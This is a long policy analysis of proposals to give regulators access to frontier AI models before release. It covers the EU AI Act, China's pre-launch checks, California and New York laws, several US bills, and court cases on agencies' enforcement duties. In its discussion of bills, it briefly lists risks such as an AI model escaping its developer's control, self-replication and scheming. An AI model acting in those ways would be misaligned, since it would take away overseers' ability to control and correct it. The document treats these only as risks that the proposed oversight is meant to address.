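OpenAI said that the three employees it fired had mishandled sensitive information and broken the trust essential to its work. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct that clearly violated its policies, but gave no specifics. OpenAI also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

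The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. According to her, the company had given her access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything and kept senior managers informed. He believes OpenAI fired the three of them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three deny leaking a story about Astra's design to the press.

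Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because it has not published its evidence. Even if the grounds were good, the dismissals may have frightened other employees out of talking to evaluators. Korbak and colleagues describe internal policies that "were being developed in real time" during the investigation. If that is accurate, even a careful employee could not have been sure what was allowed.

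A statute could establish in advance that anyone who gives information to the regulator, or to an evaluator working under the statute, is protected, and override any confidentiality agreement that forbids this. A law that protected only reports to government would not have covered conversations with METR. The statute could also require a company that dismissed an employee soon after such a conversation to give written reasons and prove to a tribunal that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The company could still punish someone who sold trade secrets or read a colleague's email without permission.

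*Certified Safe* proposes adding rewards for whistleblowers, citing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which awarded them more than $500 million in 2021. Rewards might help expose a secret deployment, but protection from dismissal probably matters more for routine conversations with evaluators.

### Does the drug model fit?

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that a regulator could simply copy drug approval for AI. They say they have not shown it to be impossible, and their objections apply less strongly to access than to approval.

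The FDA approves a particular molecule, and experience with thousands of patients adds up because they all took the same thing. But people keep altering an AI model after its developer has finished with it, by fine-tuning it or attaching software that lets it do more. This makes it unclear which version counts as new, or whether test results for one version apply to another. The businesses making these changes may also know too little about the underlying model to test it properly.

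*Certified Safe* offers a partial answer in its second approval gate, where the regulator would approve a model for stated conditions of use and any other deployment would be illegal. Drug law also allows some looseness, since doctors may prescribe an approved drug for unapproved purposes. The gate works reasonably well for a closed model, whose developer can control how customers use it, but it fails for published weights, because nobody can make everyone who downloads them follow the conditions. For those models, the regulator would have to test what a determined user could modify the model to do.

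The next objection is deep uncertainty. Drug reviewers know that many medicines strain the liver, and they have established ways to measure the damage and estimate its likelihood. AI experts can list some possible harms but cannot assign them probabilities, and there may be others nobody has imagined. *Certified Safe* largely concedes this. It notes that American rules for commercial space launches cap the expected number of casualties from certain hazards at 0.0001, and that no one could calculate such a figure for a frontier model. It suggests that regulators could instead require developers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, provided the remaining risk is not clearly unacceptable.

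That standard is workable, but its vagueness gives officials more room to act arbitrarily. Uncertainty is another reason to ask about particular known dangers instead of safety in general. It also strengthens the case for letting officials examine models, since they can't reduce it without data.

Carpenter and Ezell observe that AI has no agreed equivalent of a clinical trial. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator and developer design one for each model during training. They would agree on specific requirements and on experiments to prove that the model meets each one. The regulator would then repeat a secret sample of the experiments and add private tests of its own. Aviation regulation works somewhat like this, with a large body of standard rules and extra conditions for unusual designs, such as the 32 for the Airbus A380.

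But aviation's standard rules rest on decades of accidents and flight tests. *Certified Safe* grades twelve obstacles to its own plan and calls five of them "deep", meaning that approval will not work without significant further research. Two of the five are writing a complete list of requirements and proving that a model meets them. That assessment dates from 2024, and AISI's latest results make such proof look even harder.

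Carpenter and Ezell reply that regulators can learn. Drug trials developed over most of a century, and the FDA now often accepts early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumor, in place of evidence of longer survival. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues hope that California's disclosure law will produce similar evidence about AI, though they think the state still needs better ways to evaluate models. Carpenter and Ezell admit that learning gradually is risky because the worst harms might be hard to recover from. This is a strong reason to give officials access to models early. They can examine models and collect results before anyone agrees on a passing score, which an approval rule needs from the start.

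The last objection is that AI risks spread beyond a model's users. A drug mostly harms the people who take it, and a failed drug is harmless once shelved. But a thief can copy an abandoned model, which can then harm people who never used it. The training gate in *Certified Safe* addresses this by requiring secure data centers before the model exists.

A national approval requirement can't stop a developer from moving to a country with weaker rules. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that international agreement matters much more for AI than for medicines. As an encouraging precedent, they point out that European countries long had looser drug standards than the United States but eventually moved toward the American ones. But that took decades, and people can copy a model's weights across a border in hours.

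## AI laws and bills that compel access

No law in force gives a regulator all the powers in that draft clause. The European Union can compel a developer to let it examine a model, but probably only after the model goes on sale. China checks chatbots before they launch, and forbidden political content is among the main things it checks for. California and New York have passed laws that require documents from developers but not access to their models. Some American bills would go further, but the most detailed of them, the FRONTIER Act, would give private verifiers access instead of officials.

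### The EU's right to examine a model

The European Union adopted its Artificial Intelligence Act in 2024. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once a developer has used more than 10^25 computing operations in training. That threshold is a tenth of the usual American one, so it covers more models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, a year after the rules began to apply to developers.

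The Commission would normally start with Article 91, which lets it demand the technical documents that developers must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. If this information isn't enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model. The Commission can then require access through the company's programming interface or by other technical means, "including source code", and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Under Article 93 it can require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

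A developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each demand and set a time limit, much as the FDA must explain a request for records.

The access power in Article 92 of the AI Act doesn't expressly mention model weights or interviews with staff. The Act also gives the Commission no right to enter an AI developer's offices, although the EU's Digital Services Act lets it inspect the premises of the largest online platforms.

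More importantly, these powers may not apply before release. The Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before the developer places it on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. A developer could therefore argue that Article 92 doesn't let the AI Office evaluate an unreleased model, and the argument looks fairly strong.

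The Commission has some grounds for asking to see a model before release. Developers must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold, and they can learn this during training. According to the Act's preamble, developers should evaluate such a model before first placing it on the market. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission also treats everything a developer builds on one large training run as a single model. If a developer has been selling a model since March and plans an upgrade in September, the AI Office could argue that the upgrade belongs to a model already on the market and ask to see it in August. A developer that had started a fresh training run would have a better case for refusing.

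So the Commission may know a good deal about a new model on launch day, especially if the developer has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. Signatories generally send the AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. But developers don't need the Commission's permission to launch. This is closer to the American drug law of 1906, which let the government inspect drugs and remove them once they were on sale, than to the law of 1938. The AI Office also "may" evaluate a model but is never required to.

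Britain has no equivalent power. The Labour government promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models when it took office in 2024, but the AI Security Institute still tests models by agreement with their developers.

### China's check before launch

China controls launches through its Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023. Article 17 requires a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials have interpreted this to cover practically any chatbot open to the public. Companies apply through a provincial office and, in practice, wait for clearance before launching.

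The company runs most of the tests itself. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 kinds of risk and calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a manual check of at least 1,000 of these questions, at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model should also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The first risks listed concern "core socialist values", which include not undermining state power. The standard has much less on the dangers that worry American and British testers, such as help with making a biological weapon.

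Officials can also require a company to explain where its training data came from, how workers labeled it and how the algorithm works, and to provide technical support for an inspection. They can order a company that won't correct a violation to suspend its service. Suspension is probably a greater threat than a fine, because the company can't earn revenue from a chatbot while it is offline.

This is the closest thing to an approval rule for AI anywhere, and it shows that a government can check a large number of models before launch. It gives less evidence about whether the checks make anyone safer. It also supports the James Madison Institute's warning about political control of chatbots. An American statute could avoid such control by limiting the regulator to named physical and cyber dangers.

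The Chinese rules have a gap that matters abroad. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt companies that develop a model without offering such a service. It is at best unclear whether a developer that only publishes weights has to file anything. The power to hold back a launch may therefore not apply to the publication of weights, which no one can undo.

### What the American states collect

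California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a model, they must publish a report that includes their assessment of catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. All covered developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens someone's life. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

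SB 53 does not let state officials test models. The law's most unusual part is the quarterly summary, because it covers models the company has never released. But the company writes the summary, and the state has no right to check it against the records. In November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argued that California's choices in carrying out the law would matter for AI governance in other states and abroad. That seems right, because other legislatures have already copied the approach.

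New York's legislature approved a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the text closer to California's law. The final law takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

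Illinois has since passed its own law, SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a conservative research institute in Washington, groups the three state laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In the terms used earlier, they are notification laws. A company could lawfully release a dangerous model in California if it published the required documents and followed its own framework.

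### Bills that would send the model to officials

Three bills in the US Senate would bring models, or the results of developers' tests, to the federal government before release.

Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024), known as S. 5616, on December 19, 2024. Romney was about to retire, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later. It remains worth reading because it contains an actual power to prohibit release. It would have created a review office in the Commerce Department under a new official, the Under Secretary for Artificial Intelligence Safety, and worked in four steps:

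1. The Under Secretary designs an evaluation covering chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and no others.
2. The developer runs the evaluation on its own model and sends in the results with a written notice that it wants to deploy.
3. The Under Secretary may review the results, and can ask for any other materials needed. The review has to finish within 90 days.
4. If the developer has not done enough about those risks, the Under Secretary may prohibit deployment, with an explanation.

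The bill's evaluation would have measured how much a model increased these dangers over a baseline, defined as what a person could do without such a model. This is a sensible thing to measure, and testers have some chance of measuring it.

The bill's drafting was weaker. Review was optional (the Under Secretary "may" review a model), so an uninterested official could have let every model through. The bill banned a model's release only after the Under Secretary had prohibited it, and it did not require developers to wait for the 90 days to pass, although the Commerce Department could have set timelines by regulation. A hostile official could also have delayed the start of the 90 days, which began only when the Under Secretary accepted the developer's notice. A developer whose model was prohibited could ask for a second review and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Each step had another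 90 days, so a company that went through every stage might spend 270 days inside one department.

The bill also had a drafting mistake that defense lawyers could have used, as Ira Cardiff's did. It covered a model only if it "is accessible to users in the United States", and before release a model usually isn't accessible to anyone outside the company. A judge would probably look past this because the bill's purpose was obvious. But anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model faced up to 10 years in prison, and courts read criminal laws strictly.

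Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). Their bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and supply what the department requested, which could include code, training data and weights. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes this as a duty to submit models before they reach the market. A developer that had not complied could not lawfully deploy its model and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day if it did.

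Like section 501(j) of the drug law, the bill makes the right to sell depend on giving the government access, so the government would only have to prove that the developer withheld the model. But a developer that cooperates fully can release a model that performs alarmingly in every test, because the bill sets no passing score and doesn't let the government block a release because of the results.

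Hawley and Blumenthal intended the tests to inform a later law. According to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, the department would have 360 days to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent oversight. MIRI, a research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, welcomes the inclusion of nationalization among the options. The version introduced in the U.S. Senate requires the recommendation to draw on test results about weapons, self-replication and scheming, and to propose standards, certification and licensing requirements. Testing models before designing permanent rules addresses much of Carpenter and Ezell's concern that AI has no equivalent of a clinical trial, but it leaves the public exposed in the meantime. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists the bill's latest action as its referral to the Commerce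 Committee on September 29, 2025.

Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 bill, the *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), has the most specific access clause of the three. At least 21 days before putting a frontier model on the market, the developer would have to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to the model, including its weights, configuration files and the software needed to run it. Testers could then fine-tune the model and wouldn't depend on a connection that the company controls. Their copy could also be stolen, and the access clause sets no security standard for it.

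Warner's bill defines a frontier model as any model that shows, or "could be modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. This definition suits open-weight models better than a computing threshold would, because it covers what other people could turn a model into. But a new board in the federal standards institute would have to decide which capabilities qualify, and the bill gives it no deadline. The duty to give access has no grace period, so a developer might have to guess for months after enactment whether its model was covered.

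The penalty is at least $100,000 a day, but the attorney general must first give the developer seven days to comply by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access. A company could therefore launch without telling anyone, sell the model until a notice arrived, comply within the week and pay no penalty. That may be tolerable for a closed model, but withdrawing a model would achieve very little if the company had already published the weights.

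The fine also depends on whether the developer has obtained "voluntary security guidance" from the NSA, so the total for a company already in breach could depend on how quickly the agency wrote its advice. The bill also directs the NSA to build its test facility with resources provided under Executive Order 14110, which President Trump had revoked eighteen months earlier. These errors are easy to fix in committee, but they suggest nobody has worked through how the system would run. The bill neither requires the NSA to test the models it receives nor lets it block a release.

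### The FRONTIER Act and its private verifiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026. It is much longer than the Senate bills and divides developers into three tiers:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report safety incidents within 72 hours |
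| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; pay for an annual audit; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion in that time | Hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

A company must meet both the revenue and the spending test to move up a tier. A startup that raised $30 billion and spent it all on training, but had little revenue yet, would stay out of the top tier however capable its model was. This seems like a gap, since only the top tier has a licensed verifier.

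An auditor checks whether a large developer followed its own framework, while a verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organization (IVO), judges whether that framework is good enough. The auditor is entitled to access all records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit, but the company can require the work to be done on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. The IVO is entitled to access unredacted records, people and systems on request, and must describe in its report any material limits the company placed on its work. Its assessment covers internal deployment as well as release, which none of the three Senate bills provides for.

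Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier sends each report to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time. The FDA's private inspectors of device factories follow the same rule, which makes it harder for a company to get a report softened before officials see it. But the FDA can also inspect the factories itself. Under the Act, the government licenses the verifiers, reads their reports and can revoke their licenses, but it has no corresponding right to examine the model. If a verifier missed something, officials would have little evidence of their own to check its report against.

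The bill also does not require a new model to pass any test or review before release. The developer publishes its report before or when it deploys the model. The verifier assesses the company continuously but may report only once every six months. If it reported in January and July, a model released in February could be in use for five months before the verifier reported on it to officials. The verifier might examine the model sooner, and it would have to alert the Commerce Department within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk.

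The bill also doesn't count sharing a model with outsiders as "deployment" if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Some exclusion of this kind is necessary because sending a model to outside testers would otherwise trigger the rules on release. But a developer might call a large group of early customers evaluators to avoid those rules, much as Richardson-Merrell used the research exemption for thalidomide.

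The verifiers would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the probability and size of each. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These incidents include help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model escaping its developer's control. Although the list of dangers is reasonably precise, the weighing is imprecise because nobody can yet put a reliable probability on any of them. A verifier that expected enormous benefits from AI could approve almost anything under this test.

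The developer chooses and hires its verifier, which creates a conflict of interest. The bill limits this conflict by requiring rules on funding and independence. It also requires the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's license if models it approved fall short, unless the verifier had given proper warning. This gives verifiers a reason to be strict. A company could still choose the least demanding licensed verifier, and very few organizations have the skills to do this work.

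Verification would start slowly, too. The duty to hire a verifier would begin a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room to take on the work, and it would never begin if no such license were issued. If Congress passed the bill on March 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due on August 28. Even if the Under Secretary issued the first license that day, no company would need a verifier until August 28, 2028.

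The FRONTIER Act contradicts itself in a few places. For example, one clause gives the Under Secretary a redacted copy of each annual audit, while another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions, which would include the audit. Developers would prefer the first clause. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an anonymously cited critique, points out a more serious problem. An earlier draft by the same two sponsors gave whistleblowers across the industry protections that they could not sign away, and the Act dropped all of them. Verifiers would have a right to talk to engineers, but an engineer in the position of Korbak or Balesni would have no new protection for answering.

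### The texts side by side

| Law or bill | Who gets access | To what | When | Cost of refusal | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI Office and its experts | Documents, the model, source code | Probably only after release | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Not in advance; they can order a recall |
| China's 2023 measures | Internet regulator | Test results, data and algorithm details, the service | Before public launch | Suspension of the service | Yes |
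| California's SB 53 | No one outside the company | Officials get reports only | At release, quarterly and after incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | No one outside the company | Officials get reports only | From January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| S. 5616 (lapsed) | Commerce Department | Developer's test results and other materials | Before release | Up to $1 million a day | Yes, after a review |
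| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | The model, code, data, weights | Before release | At least $1 million a day, and a ban on release | Only if the developer doesn't comply |
| Warner's bill | NSA | The model, weights, software | 21 days before release | At least $100,000 a day, after a week's grace | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers | Records, staff, systems | Continuously, including internal use | Up to $1 million a day | Only by emergency order |

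The fines would differ greatly in effect, though they all look large. A company that only just qualified for the FRONTIER Act's top tier on revenue would take in about $4.6 million a day. Warner's minimum fine is roughly 2 percent of that, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's minimum is about 22 percent. A company in a close race with a rival might well pay 2 percent for a few weeks' lead. It would be much less willing to lose the right to sell the model, so the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's ban on release matters more than its fine.

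No bill yet combines the best provisions: Warner's list of materials, Hawley and Blumenthal's ban on releasing a withheld model, Romney's narrow question, and Obernolte and Trahan's coverage of internal deployment. None of these requires officials to approve every model. A legislature that doubts whether testers can judge a model safe could still adopt all of them except Romney's power to prohibit.

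### Proposals still being written

For a few weeks in September 2026, the Senate seemed likely to settle the matter. John Thune, the majority leader, was negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. The next day, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go, but still called the bill the most likely vehicle for action that year.

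The senators were discussing a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), which relied on a Senate aide and a lobbyist, reported that they were debating whether the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking such steps. This would have given officials only weak access, because a developer that chooses its own proof can leave out tests that went badly. The power to block unsafe models, also under discussion, would have given officials more leverage to ask for the missing results.

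By September 29 the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November elections. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had proposed principles for a law but no bill text.

Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published on October 16. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. If Hashim is right, the draft fits poorly with the company's statement in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process. Companies have an interest in how such a process is written, and legislators can infer little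 from their general support for regulation about which powers they would accept.

Two more outlines appeared in November. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, announced the SAFE AI Act on November 19. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, set civil penalties, and create an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy said that companies ought to show "they've done their homework" before a powerful system goes into wide use, and that the bill would bring in outsiders to check. In the announcement, the sponsors did not say whether those outsiders would be officials or private firms, or whether a developer would have to wait for their check. They were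 still asking for comments on the text.

The other outline, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), proposes placing independent examiners permanently inside the companies, which none of the bills would do. The proposal is based on the supervision of large banks and nuclear plants, and on the Defense Department's practice of stationing staff in contractors' factories to watch weapons being made. Federal agencies would first agree on a scale of hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and publish it within six months with the safeguards each level requires. Resident examiners would largely solve the problem of timing, because they would be there when a company dropped a test or started using a model internally, and would not have to learn everything in the last 30 days before a launch. But they might grow too close to the people they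 work beside, a familiar risk in bank supervision.

A newly elected Congress meets in January 2027, and any bill that the present one has not passed by January 3 will lapse, as Romney's did. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and both pending Senate bills will therefore have to reintroduce them, and can correct the drafting when they do.

### Whether a federal law should override the states

Much of the fight in Congress has been over preemption, the power of a federal law to displace state laws on the same subject. Developers would prefer one set of rules to fifty. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. A safety group complained that it offered too little protection in return. Bullock (2026),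 in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but thought the sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance. The FRONTIER Act narrowed the clause. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and it is aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate how people use AI and protect minors. Stan reported that the Senate negotiators' draft would also have overridden state AI laws. Jacobs, by contrast, calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". The state laws don't give officials access to models, so preempting them would do little to reduce testing now. The greater harm would come later, if Congress passed a weak law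 and then lost interest, because states could no longer require testing themselves. A fair exchange would be for Congress to displace state rules only where it has replaced them with a compulsory federal power.

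## Writing duties that a regulator cannot set aside

A federal power to test AI models will last only if later officials find it hard to get rid of. They could cancel the legal instrument that created the power, or keep the power and stop using it. Congress can make cancellation difficult by putting the power in a statute, but whether officials can quietly stop using it depends mostly on how Congress words their duties.

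### What it takes to undo each instrument

| Instrument | What it takes to undo it |
|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Either side decides to stop |
| Executive order | The president signs another order |
| Agency rule | The agency makes a new rule, usually after publishing a draft, taking comments and giving reasons that a court can review |
| Recent agency rule | Each house of Congress passes a disapproval by simple majority, and the president signs it |
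| Statute | Congress passes a new act, which usually needs 60 votes in the Senate |

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel a new agency rule without facing a Senate filibuster, and the agency may not issue a substantially similar rule afterward unless a new act allows it. Congress cancelled 16 rules this way in 2017 and 2018, most of them from the last months of the Obama administration. If an agency finished a testing rule in the autumn of 2028, a new Congress and president could cancel it early in 2029 and prevent a later administration from bringing it back. The duty to test therefore belongs in the statute itself.

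Officials can stop applying a statute without repealing it. A 2024 act barred app stores from carrying TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the act on January 17, 2025, and it took effect two days later. On January 20, President Trump told the attorney general not to enforce it, and extended that instruction several times during the year. Apple and Google put TikTok back in their stores in February.

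### Why courts rarely force an agency to enforce the law

The leading case on this kind of inaction is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection in Texas and Oklahoma complained that the FDA had never approved the drugs for executions. They asked the agency to require warnings on the labels, seize the drugs from prisons and recommend prosecuting the people who knowingly supplied them. The FDA refused. It doubted that it had authority over executions and added that, even if it did, it could choose not to use it. An appeals court ordered the agency to reconsider, but the Supreme Court sided with the FDA.

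Justice William Rehnquist's opinion held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. He reasoned that judges are badly placed to second-guess an agency's judgment about where its staff will do the most good and whether it is likely to win. An agency that does nothing also doesn't coerce anyone, and it leaves a court no action to examine. Rehnquist compared the agency to a prosecutor who decides not to bring charges, a choice that American courts have long left to the executive branch.

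The inmates argued that the drug act's ban on unapproved new drugs gave the court a standard to apply. Rehnquist called the ban "simply irrelevant" to whether the FDA had to start proceedings. This matters for an AI law modeled on section 505 because, although the 1962 rule would keep a model unlawful to release while the regulator is silent, the regulator could announce that it will not pursue anyone who releases an unapproved model. Developers would then have much less trouble from the regulator's neglect and less reason to complain about it.

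Under the Court's ruling, Congress can still overcome the presumption against review by giving an agency guidelines for using its enforcement powers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency's Discretion* explains. Rehnquist's example was a law on union elections, under which the Secretary of Labor "shall investigate" a member's complaint and "shall" sue after finding probable cause. The drug act only "authorized" the FDA to investigate.

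The justices also left open what would happen if an agency adopted a general policy so extreme that it abdicated its responsibilities. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result but wanted courts to review refusals to enforce the law, while respecting an agency's honest choices about how to use its staff. His approach would be more useful to someone trying to keep an AI testing program going, but it isn't the law, so Congress itself has to limit the regulator's discretion.

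### "Shall be refused admission"

Twenty-eight years later, another group of death-row prisoners won because they relied on a different part of the same drug act. The last American manufacturer of sodium thiopental, an anesthetic used in surgery and executions, stopped making it in 2009. Several states began buying it from Dream Pharma, a British wholesaler. The FDA detained the first two shipments because the drug was unapproved and came from companies not registered with the agency. It released them after state officials explained that the drug was for executions. In 2011 the FDA announced that it would no longer review such shipments, in deference to law enforcement.

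Under the act's import section, the FDA "shall request" samples of drugs from unregistered establishments, and a drug that appears to violate the act "shall be refused admission". In *Cook v. Food & Drug Administration*, Judge Douglas Ginsburg (2013) held that this language overcame the presumption against review. In the earlier case, "shall" applied only to punishing violators, and the agency could decide whether to investigate. The import section required the FDA to sample the drugs, examine them and turn away any that appeared unlawful.

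The ruling left officials some freedom, since they still had to judge whether a drug appeared to violate the act, and two inspectors might disagree. They also didn't have to examine every import. The FDA had warned that the section applied to 21 million lines of imports a year, but Ginsburg read the sampling duty as covering only drugs from unregistered establishments. An AI regulator would have a far smaller burden because few companies train frontier models. A duty to test every frontier model would be realistic if the law did not count each minor update as a new model.

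The FDA also objected that it sometimes let in unapproved foreign drugs to relieve shortages, as it had in 5 percent of the shortages it studied. Ginsburg answered that the agency had other ways to deal with shortages, such as asking other manufacturers to increase production, and that losing this one was "hardly an absurd result". That reading of the act seems right, but it also shows that a strict duty can prevent officials from making a sensible exception.

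Six years after the ruling, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Whether the Food and Drug Administration Has Jurisdiction over Articles Intended for ...* (2019) that a substance intended for an execution is not a "drug" under the act. The office reasoned that no one could show such a substance was safe and effective for that purpose, so regulating it would mean banning it, and Congress plainly expected executions to continue. This gave the department a way around the ruling, because the FDA has no duty to refuse a substance that isn't a drug. In RAPS's *FDA to follow DOJ memo on limiting its regulation*, an FDA spokesperson said the agency would follow the opinion as far as the court order on thiopental allowed. The order still kept out thiopental, but the FDA would no longer claim authority over other execution drugs.

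The argument had some legal basis, since the Supreme Court had used similar reasoning in 2000 to hold that the FDA could not regulate cigarettes as drugs. But the argument shows that officials can escape a firm duty by reinterpreting the definitions it depends on. An AI regulator might decide that giving a model to a thousand "trusted partners" is not a release, or that a heavily retrained model is not a new one. Congress would have to define "release" and "new model" as carefully as it writes the duty itself.

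### The postponed review of e-cigarettes

The closest precedent for an AI regulator that puts off testing is the FDA's handling of e-cigarettes. A 2009 act bars companies from selling a new tobacco product until the FDA authorizes it, unless it is substantially equivalent to an older product or exempt. The FDA must decide on a full application within 180 days. In 2016 the agency extended the act to about 25,000 more products, including e-cigarettes. This made the new products already on sale unlawful, so the FDA gave manufacturers up to two years to apply and itself another year to review the applications.

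In August 2017, without first asking for public comments, the FDA postponed the application deadline to 2021 for products that burn, such as cigars, and to 2022 for most e-cigarettes. It also dropped the one-year limit on its review, so a product could stay on sale until the agency made a decision. Between 2017 and 2018, the number of high-school students who reported using e-cigarettes rose by more than 75 percent. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other health groups sued.

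In *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Food and Drug Administration* (2019), Judge Paul Grimm of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland ruled against the FDA. The agency argued that it was only choosing when to enforce the law, but Grimm found that it had suspended the whole requirement, which was equivalent to rewriting it. He added that the act limited the agency's discretion even if this was an enforcement decision. Under the act, the FDA "shall" rule on each application within 180 days, and the grounds for refusal are listed. Congress had also written a grace period for the tobacco products the act covered from the start, but none for products that the FDA added later.

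A court that finds an agency has broken the law usually sends the matter back for the agency to fix. In July 2019, the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland set deadlines itself. The health groups had asked for applications to be due within four months. The FDA thought this was too short and suggested ten months, plus a year for its review. Judge Grimm accepted the FDA's timetable. He harshly criticized the manufacturers for filing very few applications even though the FDA had urged them to start, and he expected them to delay as long as they could unless they had a deadline.

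The order worked, but late and only in part. The pandemic delayed the application deadline from May to September 2020. By September 2021 the FDA had ruled on most of the applications, but not on those from some of the best-selling brands, including Juul.

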